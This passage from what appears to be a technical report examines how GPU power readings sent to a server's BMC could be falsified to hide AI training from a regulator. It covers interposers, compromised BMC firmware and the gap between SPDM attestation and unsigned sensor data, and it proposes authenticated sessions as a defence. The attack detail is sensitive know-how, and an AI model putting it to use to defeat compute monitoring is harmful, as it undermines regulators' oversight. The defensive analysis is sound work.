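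A parallel device can also send extra messages. *Lights Out*, Moore's 2026 talk on BMC security, lists a counterfeit part, a second-hand riser card and a network card with faulty firmware among the attacker's possible positions. Moore says that "bus membership is the only credential the MCTP path checks". A forged reply would still have to match the BMC's request, and the GPU's real reply would normally arrive too. Two replies to one request would be good evidence of interference if something on the BMC's side recorded both.

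### An interposer that altered nothing

More and colleagues built an I2C interposer and measured how much it disturbed the traffic when it was not altering the data. The host read a pulse sensor, of the kind used in wearable devices, 50 times a second. The researchers recorded 497 reads with the sensor connected directly and 497 with the interposer in between.

| Measured on the host's side | Direct | With the interposer |
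|---|---|---|
| Median time for one read | 935.375 microseconds | 943.250 microseconds |
| Standard deviation of that time | 0.050 microseconds | 1.963 microseconds |
| Time between reads | 20.001 milliseconds | 20.001 milliseconds |

The interposer added a median of 7.875 microseconds, or 0.842 percent of the time a direct read takes. The polling period didn't change, and the average readings on the two sides of the interposer agreed to within one unit.

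The name "pass-through" is slightly inaccurate for this design. The interposer read the sensor about 170 times a second, kept the latest sample and returned it when the host asked, instead of forwarding the host's requests to the sensor. The samples were typically 2.9 milliseconds old and never more than 5.9. A BMC that reads a GPU's power once a second would have trouble noticing that delay, which probably affects the reading less than averaging does. Because the interposer already answers from its own memory, it would need only a small change to return a different number.

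The interposer did leave a trace in the spread of read times, which grew almost forty-fold. Someone with a precise recording of the same server from before the installation could look for such a change, but a regulator who arrives afterwards has no such recording. The trace could also be harder to find on a GPU than on a simple sensor, because a GPU's firmware handles other tasks and its response time may vary by far more than eight microseconds.

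The team also designed a detector that observes only the host's side of the bus. It compares traffic with a clean baseline on six kinds of features: timing, the order of operations, message lengths, addresses, the sensor's internal state, and how the data change from one sample to the next. When the baseline came from a different session, the detector flagged all 16 windows (short stretches of traffic) that had passed through the interposer.

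This apparently perfect score was a false alarm caused by different lighting on the pulse sensor in the two sessions. The interposer had altered nothing. The change from one data byte to the next was zero in 0.3 percent of cases in the direct session and 28.3 percent in the other. The whole deviation came from this difference, and the detector's timing features didn't deviate. More and colleagues conclude that each trial needs a baseline from its own session.

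A regulator would have trouble detecting false power readings by comparing them with a baseline. An idle GPU's power readings barely change, while a GPU in training may produce large swings, so a baseline from one would probably raise an alarm on the other. The owner chooses the workload and can truthfully explain the alarm by saying that the workload has changed.

More and colleagues had not yet run their attack trials, so they give no detection rate. They have good evidence that an interposer can sit on one slow bus without disturbing its schedule. It is still unknown whether a monitor would catch the same interposer while it falsified readings. They present the monitor as a way to make an attacker do more work, not as a replacement for authentication.

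One of the team's laboratory checks could help inspectors. To confirm that the interposer separated the two buses, the team counted reads on each side and found about 50 a second on one and 170 on the other, which couldn't happen on a single bus. An inspector could probe both ends of what should be one link and compare the recordings. If an interposer forwarded messages one for one, the read counts would match, but if it altered a reading, the two recordings would contain different numbers. The recording equipment needs checking too, because under some conditions the team's inexpensive analyzer cut its recordings short after about half a second or 1.8 seconds, depending on the software, without reporting an error.

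### False measurements with a genuine signature

*TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018), which predates SentryBus, described an interposer that does alter messages. It was for the bus of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many computers use to record which software they started. Boone worked at the security company NCC Group.

During start-up, each program computes a fingerprint of the next program and sends it to the TPM. The TPM combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds:

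new value = hash(old value, new fingerprint)

A hash is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can recover the input from the fingerprint or find an input that produces a chosen one. Malicious software can therefore add to the record but can't restore it to what it should have been. Later, the TPM signs the result together with a nonce, so a remote party can check what the computer is running.

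TPM Genie was an interposer on the I2C bus between the main processor and the TPM. If someone had altered the start-up software, it could replace the altered version's fingerprint with the original's on the way to the TPM. The TPM would then sign a report that the original software was running. The report would be false even with a genuine signature and a fresh nonce, because the fingerprint was replaced before the TPM signed.

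Telemetry has the same weakness wherever a component signs data it received over an unprotected link. A trustworthy BMC that signed each power reading would also sign any false reading an interposer sent it. Signing protects a reading only from that point on, which is a strong argument for signing readings inside the GPU.

The interposer could also control the random numbers that the TPM supplied, and it could crash the Linux kernel by sending a reply with a false length. Boone found more than 30 similar flaws in the software that reads TPM replies. In many cases, the software accepted a length from the reply without checking it properly.

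BMC software has a similar problem, according to Moore. The BMC requests a description from each device on the management bus, and the lengths and counts in the device's reply can cause the code that interprets PLDM messages to overrun its memory. An attacker on the link might use this to take over the BMC and gain access to every reading in the server. Boone crashed a kernel but didn't take one over, so his work only suggests that a takeover is possible through GPU management links.

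Installing TPM Genie required brief physical access. TPMs often sit on small plug-in cards, and Boone estimated that a practiced person could insert an interposer in seconds. Soldering the chip to the board and running its wires through the board's inner layers would make the job slower and more visible. But these measures depend on the attacker being short of time, and an owner, unlike an intruder, is not.

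Developers fixed some of the software flaws quickly. Linux had patches for version 4.16, and one of the four other projects had its own patches when Boone published. These patches stop malformed replies from corrupting the computer's memory, but they don't stop false replies that are correctly formatted. The TPM standard already offered message authentication codes to guard against false replies, but made them optional for many commands. In the software Boone surveyed, developers generally left the codes out when they were optional.

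Linux 6.10 added protected sessions to all of the kernel's TPM traffic, according to slides from LinuxCon Japan (2024). However, the kernel requests the key for the session from the TPM over the same bus. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* says that an interposer could intercept that key and substitute another, and that other software does the full check later.

In August 2025, Google engineer Chris Fenner proposed on a Linux kernel mailing list that the feature be off by default. On his machine, the feature raised the time to record one fingerprint from 4 or 5 milliseconds to about 139. He also argued that the later check was circular, because the software that performs it is part of what the TPM is supposed to verify. Jarkko Sakkinen, who maintains the code, agreed that the feature was at most an extra layer of defense, but wanted to keep it available and base it on a permanent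 key that outsiders could certify.

The change went into version 6.18 of the Linux kernel, and *Merge tag 'tpmdd-next-v6.18-2'* gives performance problems and trouble with unusual configurations as the reasons. Seven years after TPM Genie, fixing the software flaws had mostly taken ordinary patches, but protection of the bus itself was again optional. A TPM is a security product, and its makers had far more reason to protect its bus than GPU makers have had to protect a power reading.

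### Components that are already on the board

An interposer can be a part that is already in the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the industry body that writes the TPM standard, notes that some systems already have programmable logic between the processor and the TPM. Programmable logic is a chip whose circuits the board's maker can configure after manufacture, and server boards use it for routine jobs such as connecting other components. Someone who gained remote access to such a chip might be able to alter the traffic between the processor and the TPM.

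The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) names no boards and reports no attack, and its remark is about TPMs, but it also matters for inspections of GPU servers. If the approved design includes a programmable logic chip on a GPU's sideband link, an inspector who looks for extra parts would miss an attack that changes only the chip's configuration.

An owner who orders custom baseboards could have the design itself route every GPU's management traffic through one chip. Large data-center operators already commission their own server designs, usually for cost and cooling. An inspector would normally compare a suspect board with a reference board, but the owner supplies the reference for a custom design. Comparing the board with the GPU maker's own baseboard would be more useful, and a regulator might have to require that design for monitored servers.

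In 2018 Bloomberg reported that somebody had hidden tiny spy chips on motherboards made by Supermicro, a large server manufacturer. Chen and Oswald describe that article as widely disproven. They point out that in the same year the security company Eclypsium showed how to alter the BMC firmware on several generations of Supermicro boards without adding a chip. This suggests that an attacker might be able to change the software instead of modifying the board.

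A satellite management controller falls between these cases because it is a standard part of the board but depends on its own software. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) lists three flaws in the satellite controller for AMD's MI300X accelerators. Someone who already had privileges on the controller could use two of them to crash its management services, including OpenBMC, and the third to delete files. Supermicro rates one flaw as high severity and two as medium, and lists version 24.12 of the GPU firmware bundle as the fix for the affected server.

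None of the stated effects is a false reading, so these flaws are weak evidence about spoofing. They show that satellite controllers have ordinary software faults in the interface that receives commands. An owner could also plausibly blame a crash for missing telemetry, which a regulator should consider when deciding how many gaps to tolerate.

### From the operating system to the BMC

On some servers, administrator rights on the main operating system have been enough to take control of the BMC. Chen and Oswald did this on a server with a Supermicro X11 motherboard. They had no BMC password and didn't need physical access, because the BMC accepted certain commands from the main machine without a login and didn't properly authenticate firmware updates.

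From there they reached the management bus that connects the BMC to the processor's voltage regulator. Lowering the voltage caused errors in calculations inside SGX, a protected area of Intel processors meant to be safe even from the machine's administrator. In 253 trials over about nine hours, they produced errors 194 times, and 66 of these were enough to recover a secret key. Raising the voltage far above its specified limit permanently destroyed two processors.

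PMFault demonstrates false commands rather than false readings, because the CPU's voltage really changed. But anyone with that much control over a BMC can also change the values it reports, without discovering anything more about the hardware. Control of a GPU's voltage would also make true power readings harder to interpret, but Chen and Oswald controlled only a CPU's.

The results varied by board. Two other X11 models crashed when Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage the same way. On an ASRock board, they could only cut power to the processor, but an administrator then had to physically disconnect the server to recover it. A newer Supermicro X12 board withstood the attacks. Its BMC accepted only signed firmware and filtered commands to the bus, and the main processor had no direct connection to the regulator. Supermicro had added these protections before it heard from Chen and Oswald. It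 acknowledged the problem on the X11 boards and said it was looking into fixes.

Signed firmware helps a regulator only if someone other than the server's owner holds the signing key. A cloud company that builds and signs its own version of OpenBMC can also sign a version that reports false readings. If the manufacturer holds the key, the owner would need to exploit a flaw or get the manufacturer's cooperation to do the same.

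Checking the main processor doesn't reveal a compromised BMC either. In their slides on the work, Chen and Oswald stress that SGX's attestation can't measure the BMC's firmware. A remote party could receive valid evidence about the protected program while a compromised BMC interfered with the processor running it.

More recent work suggests that BMC flaws are still common. Moore reports 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, though an attacker would need a valid login to exploit most of them. Counting the new findings raises the share of management devices on the public internet that an attacker could enter without a login from 2.0 to 22.9 percent. An owner already has the login, so these figures matter more for attacks by outsiders. A hostile state could, for instance, falsify an honest company's readings to make the company look like a cheat or to discredit the monitoring.

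In one of the two Moore examples that matter more for inspections, an attacker could use a file of saved settings to plant a program that ran whenever the BMC started. The program survived a reset and left the firmware unchanged, so an inspector who checked only the firmware's fingerprint would miss it.

The other is iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 on HPE management controllers (BMCs). It simulated a firmware upgrade while staying in place. This was a real case of a BMC giving its administrators false information, though about its own firmware and not a sensor. An inspector therefore learns little by querying a suspect BMC for its firmware version, and would need evidence from outside the BMC's control, such as a direct read of its storage chip.

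### From these devices to GPUs

None of these experiments falsified a GPU's sideband reading. SentryBus used a pulse sensor, TPM Genie used a security chip, and PMFault used a CPU's voltage regulator. The published descriptions of the AMD flaws mention only crashes and deleted files. TPM Genie does show that a device in the middle of an I2C bus can change an unauthenticated message and have the receiver accept it. That result does not depend on the message being a fingerprint. OpenBMC's format checks on power replies would not stop such a change.

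The analogies are a weaker guide to how much effort spoofing a GPU would take. A simple sensor sends a few bytes on request. A GPU or satellite controller answers discovery requests, manages packets and supports several kinds of messages, and a convincing interposer or substitute would have to do all of this. Much of the format is public, so this is more an engineering task than a research problem, but an experiment with a pulse sensor is not enough to estimate the effort.

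Some GPU readings reach the BMC over USB or PCIe rather than I2C. Boone chose I2C partly because it was the simplest bus to work with, and expected that faster ones might need more capable hardware. The I2C results are therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to interpose on USB or PCIe.

Late or repeated replies would also be harder to interpret from a GPU than from a basic sensor. According to More and colleagues, a basic sensor can't delay or replay its own messages, so such behavior must come from an interposer or the host. A GPU has firmware and can start messages itself, so a late or repeated reply might indicate an interposer, a bug in the GPU or a GPU that was briefly busy.

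The need for consistent readings helps the regulator. TPM Genie had to supply only one fixed value, which its operator knew in advance. Someone hiding a month of training would need to fake power, temperature, utilization and total energy readings that agree with each other every second and resemble a permitted workload. Replaying a recording of genuine inference might achieve that for a while, but neither TPM Genie nor SentryBus tested falsification lasting weeks.

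Some of these positions are also harder to exploit at scale than others. At eight GPUs to a server, the 12,400 A100s needed for a month-long run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fill 1,550 servers. Falsifying the readings on the link inside each server would require at least 1,550 interposers and people to install them, and an inspector could find any of these devices. The owner could send an altered BMC program to every server through the normal update system and remove it the same way before an inspection.

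For an owner who fears being caught, the BMC is therefore probably the most attractive place to falsify readings. This supports Petrie and Aarne's proposal to replace it with a device the owner doesn't control. The replacement would remove the easiest way to falsify readings across a large cluster, leaving the owner with methods that need either a physical change to every server or a compromised design.

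## Does proving the GPU's identity also prove its readings?

No. A GPU can give strong cryptographic proof of which chip it is and which firmware it runs, but it usually sends its sensor readings later, in unsigned messages. An interposer can let the proof through untouched and change only the readings.

The GPU proves its identity through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a DMTF standard that also lets a device report its firmware and open a protected session. In version 0.5 of the Open Compute Project (OCP) specification, Blocker and colleagues specify that the BMC discovers a device, then attests it, and only then starts to read its sensors.

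### What the GPU signs

SPDM attestation is a short series of requests from the BMC and replies from the GPU.

| Exchange | What the GPU returns | What protects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Versions, capabilities and algorithms | The SPDM versions, features and cryptographic methods it supports | Nothing at first, but the later challenge signature covers it |
| Certificates | A chain of certificates for its public key | The signatures of the authorities that issued them |
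| Challenge with a nonce | A signature made with its private key | The signature itself |
| Firmware measurements with a nonce | Fingerprints of its firmware and settings | A second signature |

In the first exchange, the GPU reports its capabilities as flags, including whether it can sign its measurements and whether it can exchange keys for a protected session. An interposer could try to remove the stronger options from this list so that both sides settle for weaker ones. The GPU's answer to the challenge would expose the change because its signature covers the *message transcript*, which DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines as the messages joined in the order an endpoint sent and received them. If the BMC's transcript differs from the GPU's, the signature doesn't match.

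The certificates form a chain from a root certificate that the BMC already trusts, normally the manufacturer's, down to a certificate for a key in this particular GPU. In one arrangement, the GPU extends the chain by using its permanent key to certify a second key, which it may derive partly from its firmware's fingerprint. If the firmware changes, the second key can change too.

Certificates are public, so presenting a certificate chain doesn't prove a device's identity. The challenge shows that the device also holds the matching private key. DMTF suggests at least 64 random bits for the challenge's nonce, and 64 bits allow about 18 billion billion values. Someone who had recorded answers to a million earlier challenges would have about one chance in 18 trillion of already having the answer to the BMC's next one.

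The last exchange returns what SPDM calls measurements, which are usually hashes of firmware and configuration, not power or temperature readings. The term could mislead a regulator, because a GPU can provide "fresh signed measurements" without signing its power readings.

If every check passes, the controller can conclude that a device holding a particular GPU's private key answered after the controller chose the nonce, and that this device reported certain firmware. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the firmware report matters even on a GPU that runs only signed firmware, because genuine firmware can still contain a flaw or the manufacturer may have withdrawn it. The controller should also check for debug modes, since DMTF advises against trusting a device in any mode that gives access to its keys or lets someone alter its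 firmware.

The controller can't conclude that the GPU is in this server, because the owner might have passed the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere.

This evidence can be reliable even if the BMC is dishonest. OpenBMC's *redfish spdm attestation* describes a design for offering SPDM attestation through Redfish. Redfish lets the outside client choose the nonce, so a regulator could pick one, receive the GPU's signed answer and verify it on its own computer. The BMC would only relay the messages. A power reading from the same interface has no signature for the regulator to check. If a monitoring screen showed "verified" beside a GPU and "300 W" on the next line, an inspector could easily assume that the power reading had been verified too.

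### A serial number and a certified key

For a register of chips, a certified key is much better evidence than the serial number in a card's EEPROM, because anyone who has read the serial number can copy it. Reading a GPU's certificate doesn't let anyone answer a challenge, which requires the private key. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023), an OCP specification for server components, forbids reading the private identity key after manufacture, except by the operation that signs with it, and forbids replacing the key once the device has left the secure facility that set it up.

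On NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU, the manufacturer burns the identity key into the silicon. Citing NVIDIA's patents, Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor on the GPU can read this key. They also found that NVIDIA's public sources give conflicting accounts of which processor writes the attestation report. They consider the discrepancy harmless to users because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but it shows how little documentation outside reviewers have.

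The key identifies the chip rather than the card, so if a repair shop moved the chip to another card, the key would move with it. A regulator would want to register both the key and the card's identity, and to rely on the key in a dispute.

Palmer allows a device's owner to add its own certificate chain, or even replace the manufacturer's, before putting the device into service. This is useful to cloud companies that want to mark devices as theirs, and Blocker and colleagues accordingly list a command for installing certificates. But an owner's certificate shows only what the owner has chosen to certify, so a regulator who accepts any valid certificate could be misled. A governance controller should require a chain that ends at the manufacturer's root, and treat a missing manufacturer's chain as a reason to inspect the hardware.

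### One start and an hour of polling

Suppose an owner has installed an interposer between a GPU and the BMC, and the regulator trusts the BMC completely. The times below are illustrative and assume one reading a second, though under version 0.5 devices should be ready within 60 seconds of power-on.

| Time | Event | What the interposer does | Does a GPU signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The server powers on | Nothing | No message yet |
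| 09:00:50 | The BMC finds the GPU and assigns an endpoint number | Passes the messages on | No |
| 09:00:52 | The GPU reports its capabilities and certificates | Passes them on | Yes, through the challenge that follows |
| 09:00:54 | The GPU answers a challenge | Passes it on | Yes |
| 09:00:55 | The GPU reports its firmware | Passes it on | Yes |
| 09:01:00 | Polling begins, with the GPU idle at 27 watts | Passes on 27 | No |
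| 09:05:00 | Training begins and the GPU reports 700 watts | Changes 700 to 300 | No |
| 10:01:00 | An hour of polling ends | Has changed 3,360 of 3,600 readings | No |

The BMC's record adds up to about 1.0 million joules, while the GPU used about 2.4 million. Yet everything the BMC verified at 09:00 is still true an hour later. The GPU is the right one and runs approved firmware. It also reported its power correctly every time.

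The interposer did not need a key. It could detect when attestation was taking place because every MCTP message has a type label that distinguishes SPDM from sensor traffic.

The weakness is that the readings are unauthenticated, not that they are sent in separate messages. *SPDM BoF* (2022), a slide deck from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes one SPDM exchange that establishes a device's identity and a later one that retrieves its firmware measurements. The GPU signs both, so the BMC can tie them to the same certificate chain. The bytes that encode the 700-watt reading have no signature or authentication code to tie them to anything.

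DMTF puts the content of *application data* outside SPDM's scope, and its definition of the term includes messages that travel as MCTP payloads. Sensor readings are messages of this kind. SPDM can protect them, but only if the two sides also open a secure session, which attestation doesn't require.

Attestation blocks some of the other ways to falsify a reading. A substitute device at the GPU's address can't answer the challenge unless it has help from a genuine GPU. Someone who alters the GPU's firmware risks changing its fingerprint. But attestation can't detect a false current at the sensor or a program on the BMC that changes readings after they arrive.

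The firmware fingerprint may not cover the stored resistor value used to calculate every power reading. Palmer requires measurements to include configuration that affects a device's security and to leave out run-time settings that don't. A manufacturer could reasonably leave out a resistor's calibration as a run-time setting that doesn't affect security. A regulator relying on power readings would consider it relevant to security, and should ask where each manufacturer stores the value and whether the signed report covers it.

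### Boards with a satellite controller

According to Blocker and colleagues, the BMC on a baseboard with several GPUs manages attestation through the satellite controller's Redfish interface. Each GPU signs its own evidence, so the satellite controller can't change that evidence unnoticed. But it can change the power readings, because it sends these to the BMC as its own unsigned records. The same can happen on a single card that has a satellite controller.

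In Palmer's model, a device's attestation doesn't cover other devices attached to it, and a device that relays their messages isn't responsible for checking them. The BMC would therefore have to attest the satellite controller separately. Otherwise, it might have strong evidence about the firmware in eight GPUs but none about the firmware in the device that reports their power.

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), an early draft from Microsoft and NVIDIA employees, proposes a way to collect all this evidence. One component, such as the server's root of trust, would gather the signed evidence from every other device and sign a single bundle containing a fingerprint of each piece. A regulator could then handle one bundle per server, or 1,550 for a cluster of 12,400 GPUs. This would make attestation easier to manage at scale,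 but the bundle holds ordinary attestation evidence, so it wouldn't authenticate the later sensor readings either.

### What the specifications require

Version 0.5 requires four SPDM capabilities in an accelerator. It must

- supply certificates
- answer challenges
- sign its measurements
- take those measurements afresh each time.

The list doesn't include key exchange, encryption or message authentication, which an SPDM session needs to protect sensor readings. The table of required commands also omits them. A manufacturer can therefore comply fully and still send every power reading unprotected.

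Version 0.5 describes this list as a preview of a separate OCP document, edited by Palmer. The 2023 edition of that document has the same four capabilities. OCP has since moved the text to a public repository, so anyone writing a rule should check the current wording. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, follows Palmer's edition and makes key exchange optional.

The omission isn't due to the lack of a standard. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2021) already included key-exchange messages, and DMTF's *All Published Versions of dsp0277* dates the first specification for protected SPDM messages to September 2020. The whole set, including protected messages over MCTP, became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

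A more likely explanation is that cloud companies wanted to know whether a component was genuine and up to date. Palmer asks in the introduction whether a network adapter still has its maker's firmware and whether it has the latest security patch. Signed measurements are enough to check both. For a company reading the temperature of its own GPU, a protected session would add work and guard against an unlikely attacker.

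Palmer addresses a similar gap for firmware. If a device checks firmware in an external memory chip and then loads it, someone may change the firmware between the two steps. The specification therefore requires the device to validate the firmware on every read. Power readings have no such rule, although an interposer exploits the same kind of delay between checking and use.

Palmer forbids signed measurements from including information that a device is expected to update frequently, which rules out the GPU's readings. The controller compares each fingerprint with a list of approved values. If a fingerprint included the current power draw, it would change every second and would not match any of them.

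### What manufacturers support

NVIDIA's documentation for its network adapters and data processing units (DPUs, or adapters with their own processors), for example, lists commands for certificates, challenges and measurements under SPDM 1.1, but none for key exchange (NVIDIA, 2025). It also doesn't list the capability for fresh measurements, which Blocker and colleagues and Palmer both require, though the page is brief and may be incomplete. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM* (2026) added that support for the two protected-message specifications "can be made available upon request". It doesn't specify which models qualify or who may ask.

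These devices aren't GPUs, but their traffic counts could help a regulator. An owner who prefers unprotected counts has no reason to make the request, so a regulator would have to make protected messages a condition of purchase or ask NVIDIA directly.

The H100 itself can run an SPDM session. Gu and colleagues describe one that supports confidential computing, a mode that protects a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the server. The driver on the main machine and a processor inside the GPU agree on a master key, then derive keys from it to protect the commands and data sent between them. NVIDIA designed this mode for servers whose administrator may be hostile and interfere with the connection, which is close to a regulator's situation.

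But that session ends in the driver, inside the customer's protected virtual machine. The processor at the GPU's end communicates only with the driver, and the threat model treats the BMC as a tool an attacker might use. A governance controller on the BMC doesn't have the session's keys, so it can't use the session to authenticate a sideband reading. The H100 shows that a GPU can do the necessary cryptography, which makes it harder to argue that protected readings are beyond current chips. It doesn't show whether the sideband connection offers a session of its own, or what AMD's accelerators can do.

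A regulator can test GPUs directly instead of relying only on manufacturers' documents. An inspector with a sample of each NVIDIA or AMD model could request its capabilities over the sideband, check the signed answer to a challenge, and see whether the flags for key exchange and message authentication are set. The inspector should then request a power reading outside any protected session. If the GPU still answers, its support for protected sessions is useful only to a controller that refuses unprotected readings.

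### Attesting again and again

A defender of attestation could reply that the BMC can also attest devices after start-up. Blocker and colleagues set no limit on how often it can do so, and Palmer recommends that devices be able to respond at any time during normal operation.

Repetition helps against changes to the GPU itself. Suppose an owner could run altered firmware for a random 15 minutes of each hour, and the BMC attested the GPU once an hour at an unpredictable moment. Each attempt would have a 25 percent chance of catching the altered firmware. The chance of catching it at least once in a day would be

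1 − 0.75<sup>24</sup> ≈ 99.9 percent

This assumes that the GPU takes new measurements for each check, that they cover the altered part, and that the owner can't restore the original firmware before the GPU responds. A GPU that repeated its start-up measurements would still report the approved firmware if the owner altered it after start-up.

Repeated evidence can also show whether a GPU has restarted. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, a standard format for signed evidence, has optional fields for the time since start-up, the number of starts and a value that identifies the current start. If that value is the same at 09:01 and 10:01, and the time since start-up has grown by an hour, the controller has good evidence that the GPU did not restart in between. Palmer warns that the number of starts can mislead, because some devices restart when they change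 power state.

Repeating the attestation wouldn't help against the interposer, which would forward every challenge to the GPU just as it did the first. If the BMC attested the GPU before every reading in the example hour, it would collect 3,600 valid sets of evidence and the same 3,360 false readings. Attesting at random times wouldn't help either, because the interposer doesn't have to stop or hide anything when a challenge arrives.

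Repeated attestation would be far more useful if the signed evidence included a reading. The Open Compute Project requires fields for the nonce, debug state, format, and measurements of firmware and configuration, but none for power, temperature or utilization. Manufacturers can add up to five fields of their own, with a suggested limit of 100 bytes each. NVIDIA GPUs already keep a running total of energy used, which would take only eight bytes.

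If the GPU signed that total at 09:01 and again at 10:01, the difference would be about 2.4 million joules. The BMC's readings for the same hour add up to 1.0 million, so the controller would detect the mismatch. The interposer couldn't alter the signed totals without invalidating the signatures. The profile doesn't propose this use, and it would still depend on the GPU measuring its own energy correctly. The interposer could also still change individual readings, so a controller that had to act on them within seconds would need every message protected.

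## How would an authenticated session protect each reading?

In an authenticated session, the GPU and the BMC share a secret key, and the GPU sends every reading with a check value that nobody can compute without the key. An interposer could still block readings, but the BMC would notice if it changed a reading from 700 watts to 300. SPDM already includes such sessions. How useful they would be to a regulator depends mostly on which two devices hold the key.

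### Agreeing on a key over an untrusted link

The GPU and the BMC have to agree on the key over the same link that the interposer sits on. They can do this with a key exchange, in which each device keeps one number secret and sends the other a number calculated from it. In an example with numbers far too small for real use, 5 and 23 are public.

- The BMC picks the secret number 6. It divides 5<sup>6</sup> by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
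- The GPU picks the secret number 15. It divides 5<sup>15</sup> by 23 and sends the remainder, 19.
- The BMC divides 19<sup>6</sup> by 23, and the GPU divides 8<sup>15</sup> by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret.

Someone listening on the link learns 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not 6, 15 or 2. They could find the secret by trying every possibility because these numbers are so small, but nobody knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

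The key exchange is *ephemeral*, meaning both devices pick new secret numbers for each session and delete them afterwards. Someone who later extracted the GPU's permanent private key still couldn't work out the keys of past sessions from recorded traffic.

A key exchange alone doesn't stop an interposer, which could carry out one exchange with the GPU and another with the BMC, and alter the readings it passes between them. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign its half of the exchange with its private identity key. An interposer that replaces the GPU's 19 with its own number can't produce the GPU's signature for that number.

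Each device then calculates its working keys from the shared secret. CHIPS Alliance's *SPDM*, which documents open-source firmware for a root of trust, describes handshake keys, which protect the end of the setup, and data keys, which protect the messages that follow. Each direction has its own keys, so an interposer can't send the BMC's own message back to it as if the GPU had written it. A final pair of messages confirms that both devices have the same keys.

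*Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) found that SPDM's start-up takes tens of milliseconds on a simple virtual device. Start-up would take longer on a real sideband link, because sending 2,000 bytes of certificates over a 100 kHz bus takes about 180 milliseconds. But the devices go through start-up only once per session.

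### A power reading inside the session

DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM Specification* (2023) defines the format of a protected message, and its *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025) defines how MCTP carries it. A protected message can contain any MCTP message except another protected message. NVIDIA's power reply could therefore travel in a session unchanged, and the BMC would pass the same four bytes, 2D 6A 00 00, to the same decoder.

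In version 1.3 of the MCTP specification, which DMTF published on the same day as version 2.0, an encrypted session adds these fields:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | 1 | Marks the message as protected |
| Session number | 4 | Tells the receiver which keys to use |
| Part of the sequence number | 2 | Gives the message's place in the session |
| Length of what follows | 2 | Shows where the protected message ends |
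| Length of the original message | 2 | Separates the message from any padding |
| Authentication tag | 16 | Lets the receiver detect any change |

These add up to 27 bytes. The sender can add random padding to hide the message's length, and version 2.0 has a few more fields, so 30 bytes is a reasonable round figure.

The authentication tag is a message authentication code that the sender calculates from the key, the message and the full 64-bit sequence number, which starts at zero and goes up by one with each message. A 16-byte tag has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

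The BMC's requests have tags too, so the GPU would reject a request in which an interposer had changed the averaging interval.

A session can authenticate messages without encrypting them, but DMTF requires encryption in every session between two devices that both support it. Encryption would prevent an inspector with a probe on the link from reading the power values. The inspector could still record the traffic at both ends of the link and check that the encrypted bytes match.

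### Altered, replayed, reordered and missing readings

Suppose the GPU's reply number 500 contains a reading of 700 watts, and an interposer interferes with it.

| Interference | What the BMC finds | What the BMC should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 700 to 300 | The tag doesn't match | Discard the reply and record a failure |
| Sends reply 500 a second time | It has already accepted number 500 | Discard the copy |
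| Delivers reply 501 before reply 500 | Both tags match, but the numbers are out of order | Put the readings back in order |
| Blocks reply 500 | Number 501 follows number 499 | Record a missing reading |

The message includes only the last 16 bits of the sequence number, and the BMC tracks the other 48. At one reading a second, the 16 bits repeat after about 18 hours. If an interposer saved a reading from an idle period and sent it when the 16 bits matched again, the tag would still be wrong, because the GPU calculated it from the full number. A reading from an earlier session would also fail, because that session used different keys.

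DMTF only recommends that receivers discard repeated messages, so a regulator should require the governance controller's firmware to do so. Messages that arrive out of order are less suspicious, because MCTP doesn't guarantee the order of delivery.

The session has no clock, so an interposer could delay a genuine reply and the tag would still match. The BMC therefore needs a time limit for replies. It should also check that each reply has the same instance number as its request. That number is inside the protected message, so an interposer can't change it to make an old reply look like the answer to a new request.

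An authenticated session can't deliver readings over a blocked link. An interposer can also end a session by corrupting a single message, because DMTF advises a device to end the session when the other device reports that it couldn't authenticate a message. The BMC can tell that readings are missing but not what they were. If it averaged only the readings that arrived, an owner could lower the average by blocking the link whenever the GPU was busy.

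The GPU's running total of energy used would help here, because the first total to get through would include the energy used during the gap. To hide that energy use, the interposer would have to keep blocking the totals. A regulator can write a rule about long gaps, such as requiring an inspection after a set number of minutes.

### Where the session has to end

On a baseboard with several GPUs, the simplest protection is a session between the BMC and the satellite controller, but this protects only the last part of the reading's route. Altered firmware on the satellite controller could receive a reading of 700 watts from the GPU, change it to 300, and then calculate a valid tag for it.

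A second session between the satellite controller and the GPU would also stop an interposer on that part of the route. The satellite controller could still change the reading, because it would check the GPU's tag, remove the protection, and create a new message for the BMC. Engineers call this *hop-by-hop* protection, and it lets every controller along the route read and change the message.

In *end-to-end* protection, the GPU and the BMC hold the keys, and the satellite controller only forwards packets. It can delay or block them but can't alter a reading unnoticed. MCTP allows this because a device that connects two buses can pass on messages addressed to the devices behind it. However, in the design by Blocker and colleagues, the satellite controller turns most readings into Redfish records before they reach the BMC. For end-to-end protection, the baseboard's firmware would have to forward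 the BMC's protected messages to each GPU.

When a manufacturer says a product "supports SPDM sessions," a regulator still needs to know which chip holds the key at the far end. The certificate used to open the session should show this. If the certificate belongs to the satellite controller, the session ends at that controller.

### Readings signed by the GPU

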